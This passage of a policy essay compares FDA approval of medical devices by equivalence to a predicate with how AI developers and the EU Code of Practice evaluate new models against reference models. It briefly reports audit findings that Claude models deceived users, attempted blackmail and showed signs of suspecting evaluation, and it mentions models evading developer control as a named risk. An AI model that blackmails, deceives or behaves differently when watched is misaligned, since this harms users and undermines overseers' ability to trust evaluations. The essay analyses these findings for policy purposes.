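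AdvaMed was more conciliatory by September. In a statement published in Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*, its executive vice president, Janet Trunzo, praised several of the committee's observations but still strongly opposed abandoning the pathway. The FDA also wanted to keep the pathway. According to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*, Jeffrey Shuren, director of the agency's device centre, said many of the findings matched changes already under way. The agency had published a plan for 25 improvements that January.

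Ubl's point about the replacement was strong, because the committee itself accepted that the FDA did not yet have the information to design a new system. Shapiro later estimated that designing one and moving to it would take decades. The claim of overwhelming safety is harder to accept on AdvaMed's word, because its members would have had to pay for stricter testing.

### What comparison saves

A 510(k) saves months of review and more than $600,000 in FDA fees, but most of the saving comes before a company submits anything.

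For *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010), Josh Makower and colleagues surveyed more than 200 medical technology companies. MedCity News reported the average costs of taking a product from concept to market:

| | 510(k) product | PMA product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending linked to FDA requirements | $24 million | $75 million | $51 million |
| Other spending | $7 million | $19 million | $12 million |
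| Total | $31 million | $94 million | $63 million |

Today's difference in fees is only about 1% of that $63 million. Industry associations sponsored the survey, and its figures are now 16 years old. They also overstate what a company would save by taking the same device through 510(k), because PMA products tend to be riskier and more complex. Even spending unrelated to the FDA was more than twice as high for PMA products. The researchers did not consider comparison cheap either, since more than three-quarters of the cost of a 510(k) product was linked to the FDA.

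Lighter review may also lead to better products. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, credits the FDA's 1994 relaxation of its contact lens rules with helping to produce a breakthrough in soft lenses and a patent valued at $930 million. The rule change had taken nearly a decade, largely because the agency relied on manufacturers' proprietary data. This is one successful case, and a patent's value does not measure the benefit to patients.

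### Why years of use count as evidence

A predicate can also have a record of use in ordinary practice, which no new device has. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000. A trial with 300 patients has about a 3% chance of including even one such case, and if nobody in the trial is harmed, the result rules out only rates above roughly 1%. If 100,000 people have used the predicate, about ten of them will have been harmed, which is enough for doctors to notice a pattern if they report the cases. A long record of use can also reveal faults that take years to appear, such as an implant wearing out in its eighth year, which a two-year trial would miss.

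The FDA takes this record into account. Its 2014 guidance allows more limited performance testing for device types that have a long history of safe use and work in a well-understood way, but a pattern of adverse events may lead the agency to reconsider what it asks for. Shapiro adds that the device types on sale in 1976 had been in use for at least 38 years when he wrote, long enough that the FDA and doctors would have known of any widespread danger. Even the Institute of Medicine accepted that continued use gave some confidence in the older devices.

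However, this argument is hard to reconcile with Shapiro's case for adaptability. The predicates in his sample had a median age of under five years, and the newest, at one month old, had almost no record of its own. Decades of experience with artificial hips show which problems to test for, but not whether a hip cleared last month has any of them.

### The same argument for AI models

Relying on comparison also gives AI developers' evaluators more time to develop better tests, because they repeat fewer old ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ties scrutiny to the size of the risk and does not require developers to duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate". In the Code's main procedure, this covers earlier assessments of the same model. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies similar reasoning to a different model. Under the Code, developers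 also run quick tests at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training, and assess the model more broadly or deeply if the results warrant it.

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months partly because frequent testing had taken priority over improving its methods. In the same update, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and counting the best one, or having it reason step by step. Without these techniques, a test can underestimate what a model can do, however often the developer repeats it.

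*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside commentary on the update, called the six-month rule acceptable for now. Its author expected to prefer testing the final model before each release once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up, but acknowledged that such tests are costly, delay the release and give developers a reason to rush.

#### A developer with eight releases a year

Suppose a developer releases eight models a year and one team evaluates each of them for 20 working days, the period the Code gives as appropriate for most evaluations. With about 250 working days in a year, a new model arrives every 31 working days on average. The evaluations take 160 days, or 64% of the team's year, and leave about 11 days between one model and the next for investigating odd results and building new tests.

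Now suppose that two of the eight models are major advances and six are minor updates, and that comparing an update with its reference model takes three days. The team spends 40 days on the major models and 18 on the updates, which frees 102 days. It could double the time it spends on each major model and still have 62 days left for improving its methods.

Under the Code, most of the saving would go to outside evaluators, because the developer still has to assess each model internally. The 20-day guideline applies to outside evaluators too, so exempting six updates would save them about 120 working days for each type of risk. Qualified evaluators may be hard to find, and a developer is allowed to go ahead without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, produces nobody suitable. Whether or not outside evaluators take part, the saving improves safety only if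 people spend the extra days on better tests, and a developer could instead use them to release models faster.

#### Why a difference can be easier to measure than a level

In some tests, a comparison may also be more reliable than a score on its own. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, in simulated conversations, it scored both on eight traits, including deception of the user and cooperation with misuse. It warned readers not to rely on the absolute scores, because these depended heavily on which scenarios the auditor ran, but it expected differences between the models' scores to be interpretable.

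If the choice of scenarios raises both models' deception scores by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. Similarly, a scale that reads two kilograms too high still gives the correct difference in weight between two parcels. Anthropic built the conversations for both models from the same 290 starting instructions, which makes an equal error more likely.

The error does not cancel out if the two models respond differently to the test. Opus 4.1 showed slightly more signs of suspecting that it was being evaluated, so the audit may have distorted its scores by a different amount. The maker of a glucose meter can avoid this problem by checking both meters against a laboratory instrument, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's tendency to deceive. The difference between two models' scores also does not show whether either model is acceptable. For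 example, the two versions attempted blackmail at similar rates, but those rates were too high to be reassuring.

### If the reference is unsafe

The most obvious objection is that the argument fails if the reference product is unsafe, because close resemblance to an unsafe product is a reason to expect harm. Defenders of comparison can accept this, since they do not expect the comparison to prove that the reference is safe, which requires separate evidence.

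For devices, Shapiro points to the FDA's classification of each type, the record of use and the agency's powers to correct mistakes. Reviewers often ask for data on problems that have appeared in earlier devices of the same type. By 2014 the FDA had rescinded about 100 clearances, for reasons that included gross safety problems and fraudulent data. It can also move a whole type of device into Class III and require premarket approval even for products already on sale, as it proposed that year for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse. The FDA can use these powers only after someone notices the harm, so they do little for the first patients affected.

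An AI reference model has a much shorter record. Opus 4 had been on sale for less than three months when Anthropic released Opus 4.1. A few months of heavy use can expose common faults but provides little evidence about a rare catastrophe. The first premise therefore depends mainly on the reference model's own full assessment, which the EU Code does not require for models that predate the Code.

The second premise is also harder to establish for AI. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic observed that each new generation of models has emergent capabilities, which make future models' properties unusually hard to anticipate. A defender of comparison can answer that this is a problem for comparing models from different generations, but not for comparing a model with a minor update to it. The developer would then need a reliable way to tell a minor update from a new generation.

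Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument:

| Evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A clinical trial or full assessment of the reference | Whether the reference is acceptably safe |
| Incident reports and recalls from the reference's years of use | Whether the reference is acceptably safe |
| Bench tests or benchmarks run on both products | Whether the difference is small |
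| Records of changes in design, materials or training | Whether the reviewer understands the difference |
| A clinical trial or full assessment of the new product | Whether the new product is acceptably safe |
| Failure rates among products that passed by comparison | Whether the argument works in practice |

In a predicate chain, the conclusion about one device becomes the first premise of the argument for the next. To support that premise independently, a reviewer needs evidence about the predicate other than its FDA clearance.

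## The case that comparison cannot show safety

Critics of approval by comparison argue that independent evidence about the predicate often does not exist. An Institute of Medicine committee made this argument in 2011, in a review the FDA had commissioned.

### The committee and its two questions

The FDA asked for the review in September 2009. According to a news report, MDedge's *IOM*, some cleared devices had caused problems, while manufacturers complained that the process was too burdensome. The agency asked the committee whether the process served patients and innovation as well as it could and, if not, which changes to the law, the regulations or the FDA's own administration would help.

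The 12 members studied the history of the legislation, the FDA's handling of submissions, data on cleared devices in use and how other countries regulate devices. They based their main conclusion on what the law requires reviewers to decide, not on a count of failed devices.

A month before the committee reported, the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, petitioned the FDA to disregard the committee's advice, arguing that its members did not include product developers familiar with clearance or patients who stood to benefit from new devices. The committee's chair, David Challoner, described the membership differently at a hearing in November 2011, recorded in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Medical Devices* (2014). He said that he had spent six years on the board of a large device company, that two members were lawyers who had worked mostly in the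 device industry, and that another had taken a device through the process. He also said the members were surprised to find themselves unanimous.

### Why a clearance does not establish safety

The committee concluded (Conclusion 7-1) that Congress, with some exceptions, had not intended the 510(k) process to evaluate whether devices are safe and effective. A clearance is technically a classification, which moves a new device out of Class III. Unlike premarket approval (PMA), clearance does not require an independent demonstration that the device is reasonably safe.

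Any assurance therefore has to come from the predicate. A few predicates can provide it because they went through PMA before the FDA moved them to a lower class, and others can because they entered by the De Novo route, where the manufacturer had to show safety and effectiveness. But most predicates either were on sale before 1976 or were themselves cleared through 510(k), usually through a chain of comparisons that leads back to a device from before 1976.

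Nobody had systematically assessed those older devices one by one. When the FDA classified them, panels of outside advisers considered the risks of each type and recommended a class for it, but neither the panels nor the agency examined the clinical safety or effectiveness of individual products. A chain of equivalence can therefore start from a device that nobody ever showed to be safe.

Suppose an implant sold in 1975 fails in 5% of patients, and nobody has measured this. Ten manufacturers then show in turn, correctly, that their implant performs exactly as well as the previous one. The tenth implant still fails in 5% of patients, and more careful comparisons would not reveal this. For this reason, the committee thought the process could not become an evaluation of safety while the standard remained equivalence to any previously cleared device.

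In his defence of the pathway, Shapiro answers that classification was itself a judgement about safety, because the FDA put a type of device in Class II only if special controls would be enough to manage its risks. However, the committee found that the FDA had never written special controls for the vast majority of Class II types. For those types, the main safeguard before sale was comparison with a predicate.

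The exceptions in Conclusion 7-1 concern new technology, for which the FDA may ask for clinical studies. About 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of these equivalent. Reviewers may have been lenient, or manufacturers may rarely have completed submissions they expected to fail. In either case, the FDA used the clinical data to judge whether the new device was as safe as the old one.

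#### What the committee did not claim

The committee found the information on devices in use too poor to support a confident conclusion that cleared devices were safe or unsafe, though it saw no public-health crisis.

Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the same Senate hearing that the safety record was very good. He had studied all 118 Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of those involving 510(k) devices, only 43 had causes that a review before sale could in theory have caught. Those 43 recalls equal about 0.22% of the submissions in a typical five-year period.

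This is useful evidence against the idea that clearance lets through many dangerous products, but it does not refute the committee's argument. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, which is one reason the committee considered recalls a weak indicator of safety. Hall's percentage also counts submissions instead of patients, so the DePuy ASR artificial hip counts as one recall, although surgeons had implanted it in nearly 100,000 people, according to testimony by Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

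### The proposed replacement

The committee's Conclusion 7-2 was that nobody had the information to tell whether the 510(k) process helped or hindered innovation. The committee defined innovation as an improvement in the quality or efficiency of health care or in access to it. Industry studies, including the survey by Makower and colleagues, were mostly about how easy review was and how quickly products reached the market. Under the committee's definition, getting a device to market quickly is not innovation if the device is no better than existing ones.

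The Institute of Medicine committee recommended that the FDA gather the information needed to design a new system for Class II devices, and that Congress then replace the 510(k) process. The new system would have to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life, combining review before sale with monitoring afterwards. The committee suggested piloting a modified De Novo process as a possible basis for this system. Under the modified process, the FDA would develop special controls faster, use more outside experts and sometimes clear a device on condition that its manufacturer monitored it in use. The committee did not recommend repairing the 510(k) process itself, because it considered repairs a poor use of the FDA's scarce resources.

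The committee thought that the performance of comparable devices could still be part of the evidence in the proposed system. Under 510(k), a device passes if it is equivalent to its predicate, whereas a reviewer in the proposed system could use the same comparison, along with other evidence, to decide whether the device was safe.

Dropping predicates would not automatically make review strict. The committee noted that other countries with strong device markets did not approve devices by comparing them with predicates, but Curfman warned senators against copying Europe, where private bodies approved devices without requiring proof that they helped patients. He cited Wingspan, a stent for narrowed blood vessels in the brain, which European reviewers approved in 2005 after a study of 45 patients with no control group. The FDA allowed limited use under an exemption for rare conditions. Neither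 decision depended on a predicate, and both relied on weak evidence. A later randomised trial found that 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given only medical treatment.

### Why the pathway survived

The FDA rejected the main recommendation the day the committee published it. Andrew Seaman, who covered the story for Reuters, recalled in *FDA balks at medical device shakeup* (2013) that the agency "basically said thanks, but no thanks". According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of FDA 510(k) Process*, the FDA invited public comments and scheduled a September meeting, but pointed out that the recommendations were not binding and that a new system might need an act of Congress.

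The consumer group Public Citizen agreed with the committee. In *Public Citizen Applauds IOM's Findings and Recommendations*, Carome urged the FDA to stop trying to save a process that was "broken and cannot be fixed". His colleague Sidney Wolfe had already complained, in *FDA Dodges Responsibility Regarding Medical Device Approval, Defers to IOM*, that the agency was postponing several of its proposed reforms until the committee reported.

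Senators disagreed about what was wrong. Tom Harkin, who chaired the November hearing, thought most Americans would be alarmed to learn how the FDA cleared devices, and Richard Blumenthal called the system defective in both concept and practice. Richard Burr complained that clearances were taking 43% longer than a few years earlier. Barbara Mikulski understood the committee's message as "dump it and deal with it", and asked who would design the replacement when Congress was struggling to pass any bills. Challoner replied that the committee expected the transition to take about five years, and that better monitoring of devices on the market could help patients immediately.

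Hall, Curfman and several senators also supported better monitoring. Harkin then said the obstacle was that Congress had not funded it reliably and the FDA could spend manufacturers' fees only on work done before a device went on sale.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The Institute of Medicine Report on the FDA 510(k) Device Clearance Process* (2011), correctly predicted that the pathway would remain for years. Many members of Congress were reluctant to support a new system that opponents could portray as bad for innovation and jobs. FDA Law Blog's *IOM Recommends Replacing 510(k) Clearance Process "As Soon As Reasonably Possible"* objected that the committee's principles for a replacement, such as sound science and predictability, were uncontroversial but gave the FDA little to build on. Curfman blamed the pathway's survival on intense pressure from the device industry. That pressure was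 real, but the committee had also asked Congress to replace a working route to market with a system nobody had designed, while stating that there was no crisis.

### AI reference models without a full assessment

Anthropic's old rule largely avoided the problem of an unassessed starting point, because the reference was always a fully assessed model, as Opus 4 was for Opus 4.1. The current policy requires only a public analysis of the reference model's relevant risks. That analysis may be thorough, but it need not be the full assessment that the old rule required.

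The EU Code of Practice comes closer to the situation of 1976, because it accepts models released before 10 July 2025 as references even if they never went through its assessment process. Anthropic had fully assessed one such model, Opus 4, under its own policy. But any model released before September 2023 predates the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although its developer may have tested it in other ways.

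The Code reduces the gap by also requiring that the developer know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A developer that never tested a model for a particular danger may have no grounds for concern, so the second requirement means little on its own. The protection therefore depends largely on how much knowledge the AI Office, which oversees the Code, treats as enough.

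Unlike an old implant, an old AI model can also be safe because of its low capability. A model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to give much help to someone building a biological weapon, even if nobody has fully assessed it. A developer could check this with a fairly inexpensive test, which would provide the direct evidence about the reference that the committee found missing for devices. The lack of such evidence matters most for the strongest models released shortly before the Code, because they are the most useful references for new frontier models and the least likely to be safe because of low capability.

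### Approval against an absolute standard

The alternative is to judge each model against a fixed requirement, regardless of earlier models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for the United States, calls this "approval regulation". Under it, a company may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

The proposal adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large threshold of computation:

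1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its capabilities will progress and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release in a "Certification Basis", and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
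4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator permits its release under stated conditions, with further safety measures while it is in use.

*Certified Safe* cites the FDA's treatment of drugs and medical devices as a success for approval regulation. Drugs and devices that go through premarket approval (PMA) fit the paper's definition of approval regulation, but most devices the FDA reviews go through 510(k), where the experiments, if any, need only show equivalence to an earlier device. An "FDA for AI" could therefore mean a regulator that holds new models to an absolute standard or one that compares them with earlier models.

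In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms, and the many companies that develop and deploy a model share responsibility for it. They thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

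A safety case is another way to apply an absolute standard. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four possible arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024): the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model could do harm but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. In its comprehensive assessments, Anthropic relied mainly on the first argument and looked for evidence that a model lacked dangerous skills. A safety case can include a comparison with an earlier model, but it also has to explain why the earlier model was safe.

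#### Proposals in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that AI models might be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It made government review voluntary and cut the maximum review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the order was not an "FDA for AI" and expressly ruled out new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

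Pressure for binding rules grew in the autumn. OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a draft law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys advanced systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

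Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

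These schemes lead to different results when the evidence is inconclusive:

| Scheme | Who must show what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The manufacturer: equivalence to a predicate | No clearance, but the manufacturer can submit better data |
| *Certified Safe* | The developer: the model meets every requirement for release | No release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government: a foreseeable, imminent risk above a stated level of harm | The release goes ahead |
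| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, because review is voluntary | The release can go ahead |

### Whether anyone can write the standard

The main objection to an absolute standard is that nobody yet knows how to define or test one for a general-purpose model. A glucose meter has one job, and testers can check its readings against those of a laboratory instrument. But people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes, and it may cause harm in ways that its developer did not think to test.

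Supporters of approval regulation acknowledge much of this. *Certified Safe* identifies five main challenges, including writing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. A November policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), notes that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI has no comparable way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. It would give federal agencies six months to create one. Lorica (2026) raised a similar problem in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asking who would set the criteria in rules for models that developers use internally to build their successors, and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

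Anthropic's draft bill states its limit as a number of deaths and a sum of money, but no experiment can directly measure whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths. Evaluators have to infer the risk from substitutes, such as how much a model helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Aircraft engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in flight, but AI evaluators have no equally well-tested link between their measurements and the harm they want to prevent.

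*Certified Safe* therefore recommends work on better evaluations and on conditions for release well before any approval system begins. The Institute of Medicine similarly advised the FDA to collect information before Congress replaced the 510(k) process. Challoner estimated that this transition would take five years, which would be a very long time in AI.

But the lack of an absolute standard is also a problem for comparison, because someone has to judge that the reference model is acceptably safe. Without a standard for that judgement, a successful comparison supports only the weaker claim that the new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. This may justify a minor update, since refusing the update would leave people using the older model. It cannot justify releasing a model much more capable than any before it, because no earlier model is similar enough to serve as its reference.

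## The case for keeping comparison but restricting the reference

Many reformers would keep approval by comparison but restrict which products can serve as the reference, or predicate. They agree with the Institute of Medicine committee that equivalence to a poor predicate proves little, and conclude that manufacturers should have to use better ones. They disagree about how widely to apply such limits. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that some critics consider reliance on predicates unsound for every device, and others only for high-risk or technologically complex ones.

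### How much choice a manufacturer has

The manufacturer proposes the predicate and does not have to list the alternatives. It can choose a competitor's device or an old one. In 2018, nearly 20% of new clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, although Shapiro's sample suggests that most predicates are much newer.

A manufacturer can often choose a recalled device as a predicate too, because only a removal initiated by the FDA rules a device out. A recall by the device's own manufacturer usually leaves it available. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that about 4.3% of cleared devices had a predicate with an ongoing recall. That figure does not show whether such devices fail more often.

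The predicate can also be a very different product. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies the origin of a tumour by comparing its gene activity with that of 15 common tumours. Its predicate was software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and the predicate for that software was a system for detecting illegal drugs. The three products had little in common except that each used a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

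The FDA's main way to exclude a whole type of device is to move it into Class III. Gottlieb and Shuren (2018), the FDA's commissioner and the head of its device centre, reported in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D.* that the agency had made 1,758 devices ineligible as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. The excluded types included metal-on-metal hip implants, automated external defibrillators and vaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse. That 42-year total is only a little more than half the number of devices the FDA cleared in 2017. Gottlieb and Shuren acknowledged that reclassification takes too much time and work to be a quick response to a safety problem.

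### The proposal on old predicates

In the same statement, Gottlieb and Shuren proposed publishing a list of devices that the FDA had cleared by comparison with predicates more than ten years old. They did not consider these devices unsafe, but they expected the publicity to push manufacturers towards newer predicates and more modern safety features. They also considered retiring some old predicates, though the FDA might have needed help from Congress to do so.

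When the FDA asked for comments in January 2019, Gottlieb and Shuren conceded that old predicates were necessary for some well-established technologies that did not need improvement. By 2023 the agency had moved away from age as the main criterion. Its draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), explains that an older implant may have years of safety data, whereas newer software may have better protection against hackers. A single age limit would therefore have helped with some devices and removed useful evidence for others.

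### Fixed criteria instead of a direct comparison

Gottlieb and Shuren's more ambitious plan was the Safety and Performance Based Pathway, in which the FDA publishes tests for a type of device and the results a device must achieve. The maker of a urinary catheter, for example, can test its product against those criteria instead of against an earlier catheter. Gottlieb and Shuren wanted this pathway to become the primary route for 510(k) devices and eventually to replace comparison with a specific predicate.

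The FDA finalised the framework in January 2019, but writing the criteria took longer. The first two sets, for skin electrodes and urinary catheters, appeared more than two years after the agency first proposed the pathway, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA finalizes first device-specific safety and performance based pathway guidances*. By March 2026 the list in the FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* had grown to ten device types, including bone screws, surgical sutures and soft contact lenses for daily wear. All ten are simple, familiar products, and they make up a tiny fraction of the device types the FDA regulates.

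The pathway still requires a manufacturer to name a predicate, and the new device must have the same indications for use, a narrower condition than the usual requirement of the same intended use. Gottlieb and Shuren meant the criteria to reflect the performance of modern predicates. The important change is that the required result stays the same from one clearance to the next. If every suture must withstand the same load, a manufacturer cannot justify one that fails at that load by comparing it with a weak predicate.

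Two academics, Rathi and Ross, thought that setting criteria in advance could make evaluations more consistent, MedTech Dive reported. But they noted that fewer than 10% of Class I recalls involve clinical risks that testing before sale might have revealed. Most Class I recalls have other causes, such as manufacturing mistakes, which a better choice of predicate would not prevent.

### The 2023 draft guidance

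The FDA's 2023 draft asks a manufacturer to start with all the predicates it could lawfully use and then narrow the list. Where possible, it should choose a predicate that meets four conditions:

- The FDA cleared it using well-established test methods, such as those in a currently recognised standard.
- It has continued to perform safely in use. If the batteries of an infusion pump often fail and cause serious injuries, the manufacturer should look for another pump.
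- It has no unresolved safety problem related to its design or to how people use it.
- It has not had a recall because of its design. A catheter whose tip breaks because the material is inadequate would not meet this condition.

The manufacturer would explain its choice in the public summary of its submission. If no predicate meets the conditions, the manufacturer could still use a flawed one but should describe how the new device deals with the known problem.

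This exception weakens the rule, but with good reason. Duodenoscopes, flexible instruments that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, can spread infections if hospital staff do not clean them properly. Manufacturers responded with safer designs, some with disposable parts. If the FDA had barred all the older duodenoscopes as predicates, the makers of the safer ones might have had to use a slower route to market.

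All four conditions are recommendations, and the draft does not change the legal test for equivalence. The trade publication BioWorld still warned that companies might see the draft as little more than an attempt to limit which devices they could cite.

The FDA has not yet finalised the guidance. In March 2026 its website still labelled it a draft, not for implementation. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* (FDA) put it on the "Under Construction" list, which ranks below the two lists of documents the agency planned to publish that year. The FDA aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and on all within five, as resources permit. For this draft, the three-year date falls in December 2026. The agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on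 AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Substantial improvement

In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, published after a run of safety scandals, Rita Redberg and Sanket Dhruva called for a move from substantial equivalence to "substantial improvement". Its opening, reproduced in Wonder (2019), *Moving from substantial equivalence to substantial improvement for 510(k) devices*, describes how Essure, a device for female sterilisation, and transvaginal mesh left the market after a critical documentary, and cites news reports that the FDA had kept more than a million adverse event reports from public view.

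If every new device had to be better than its predicate, devices could not gradually get worse over a series of comparisons, at least in the qualities that reviewers measured. But a device that was just as good and half the price would not be cleared. The first manufacturer could keep competitors out until they found an improvement, and patients might lose access to cheaper products. Proving an improvement can also require a large clinical trial, particularly when existing devices rarely fail. Limiting the requirement to high-risk implants would avoid much of this burden, but Congress has not adopted the idea.

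### Using the predicate's record to direct scrutiny

Regulators could also allow every lawful predicate but look more closely at submissions whose predicates have a worrying record. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) tests an algorithm for doing this.

Researchers collected more than 31,000 submissions from 2008 to 2020, along with recall records up to 2021. The FDA's public data do not directly link devices to their predicates, so they wrote a program to extract the predicates from the summary documents. They trained machine-learning models to estimate a device's risk of recall using only information available when its manufacturer applied.

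The best model had an AUC of 0.78, which means it would give a randomly chosen recalled device a higher risk score than a randomly chosen device without a recall about 78% of the time. The number of recalls among a device's predicates, especially recent ones, and the age of the predicates were both significant predictors.

The researchers then set two thresholds. The algorithm recommends clearance if the predicted risk is below the lower one and rejection if it is above the upper one. Cases in between go to FDA experts. The researchers chose the thresholds to reduce recalls while limiting the number of expert reviews.

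| Measure | FDA practice | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.3% | About 6.9% |
| Review workload | 100% | 59.5% |

Zhalechian and colleagues estimated that the policy would save about $1.7 billion a year by avoiding the replacement of faulty devices.

These results come from past data, not from a trial at the FDA. If the agency used the algorithm, manufacturers could learn to cite predicates with clean records without making their own devices safer, and the predictions would become less accurate. The algorithm would also reject some devices that would never have been recalled. Automatic rejection would be hard to reconcile with current law too, because a high predicted risk does not show that a device fails the test of equivalence. The FDA could more easily use the score to decide which submissions deserve a longer review.

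### Three possible references for an AI model

AI developers similarly have to choose a reference. They can compare a new model with their own last fully assessed model, a rival's model or a fixed limit on risk.

| Reference | What a successful comparison supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own last fully assessed model | The new model is about as safe as one the developer has studied closely | The earlier assessment may have missed something |
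| A rival's model | The new model adds little to the risk that already exists | The rival's model may be dangerous, and the developer usually knows less about it |
| A fixed limit | The risk is below a level chosen in advance | Nobody has a reliable way to set or measure the limit |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines these approaches. Its exemption for similarly safe or safer models depends on a reference model the developer knows well, usually one of its own. The Code also requires developers to define tiers of risk and decide in advance what they will accept. These tiers work as fixed limits, although each developer sets its own.

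A rival's product is harder to use as a reference in AI than in medicine. The FDA has reviewed most of the devices that a manufacturer might cite, even if only by comparing them with earlier devices. An AI developer may know little about a rival's model beyond what the rival has published and what the developer can learn by using it.

### Marginal risk

A developer that compares its model with a rival's is often making a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. A model with low marginal risk is not necessarily safe, because a model that gives dangerous advice may add little risk if a rival's model already gives equally dangerous advice.

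#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain that the second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to argue for regulation to the US government.

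Version 3.0, from February 2026, made marginal risk a regular part of Anthropic's assessments, and each Risk Report covers it along with the overall risk. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because the marginal risk is low, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company committed to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But it now presents some stronger measures, such as security against theft by governments, as recommendations for the whole industry.

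Anthropic reasoned that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund consider this collective problem real, but they point out that the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not. They prefer the new policy's openness, but think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

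#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

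The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's, so the minimum depends on the rival. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet this condition. Whether the clause allowed the reduction would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

#### The EU Code's security exemption

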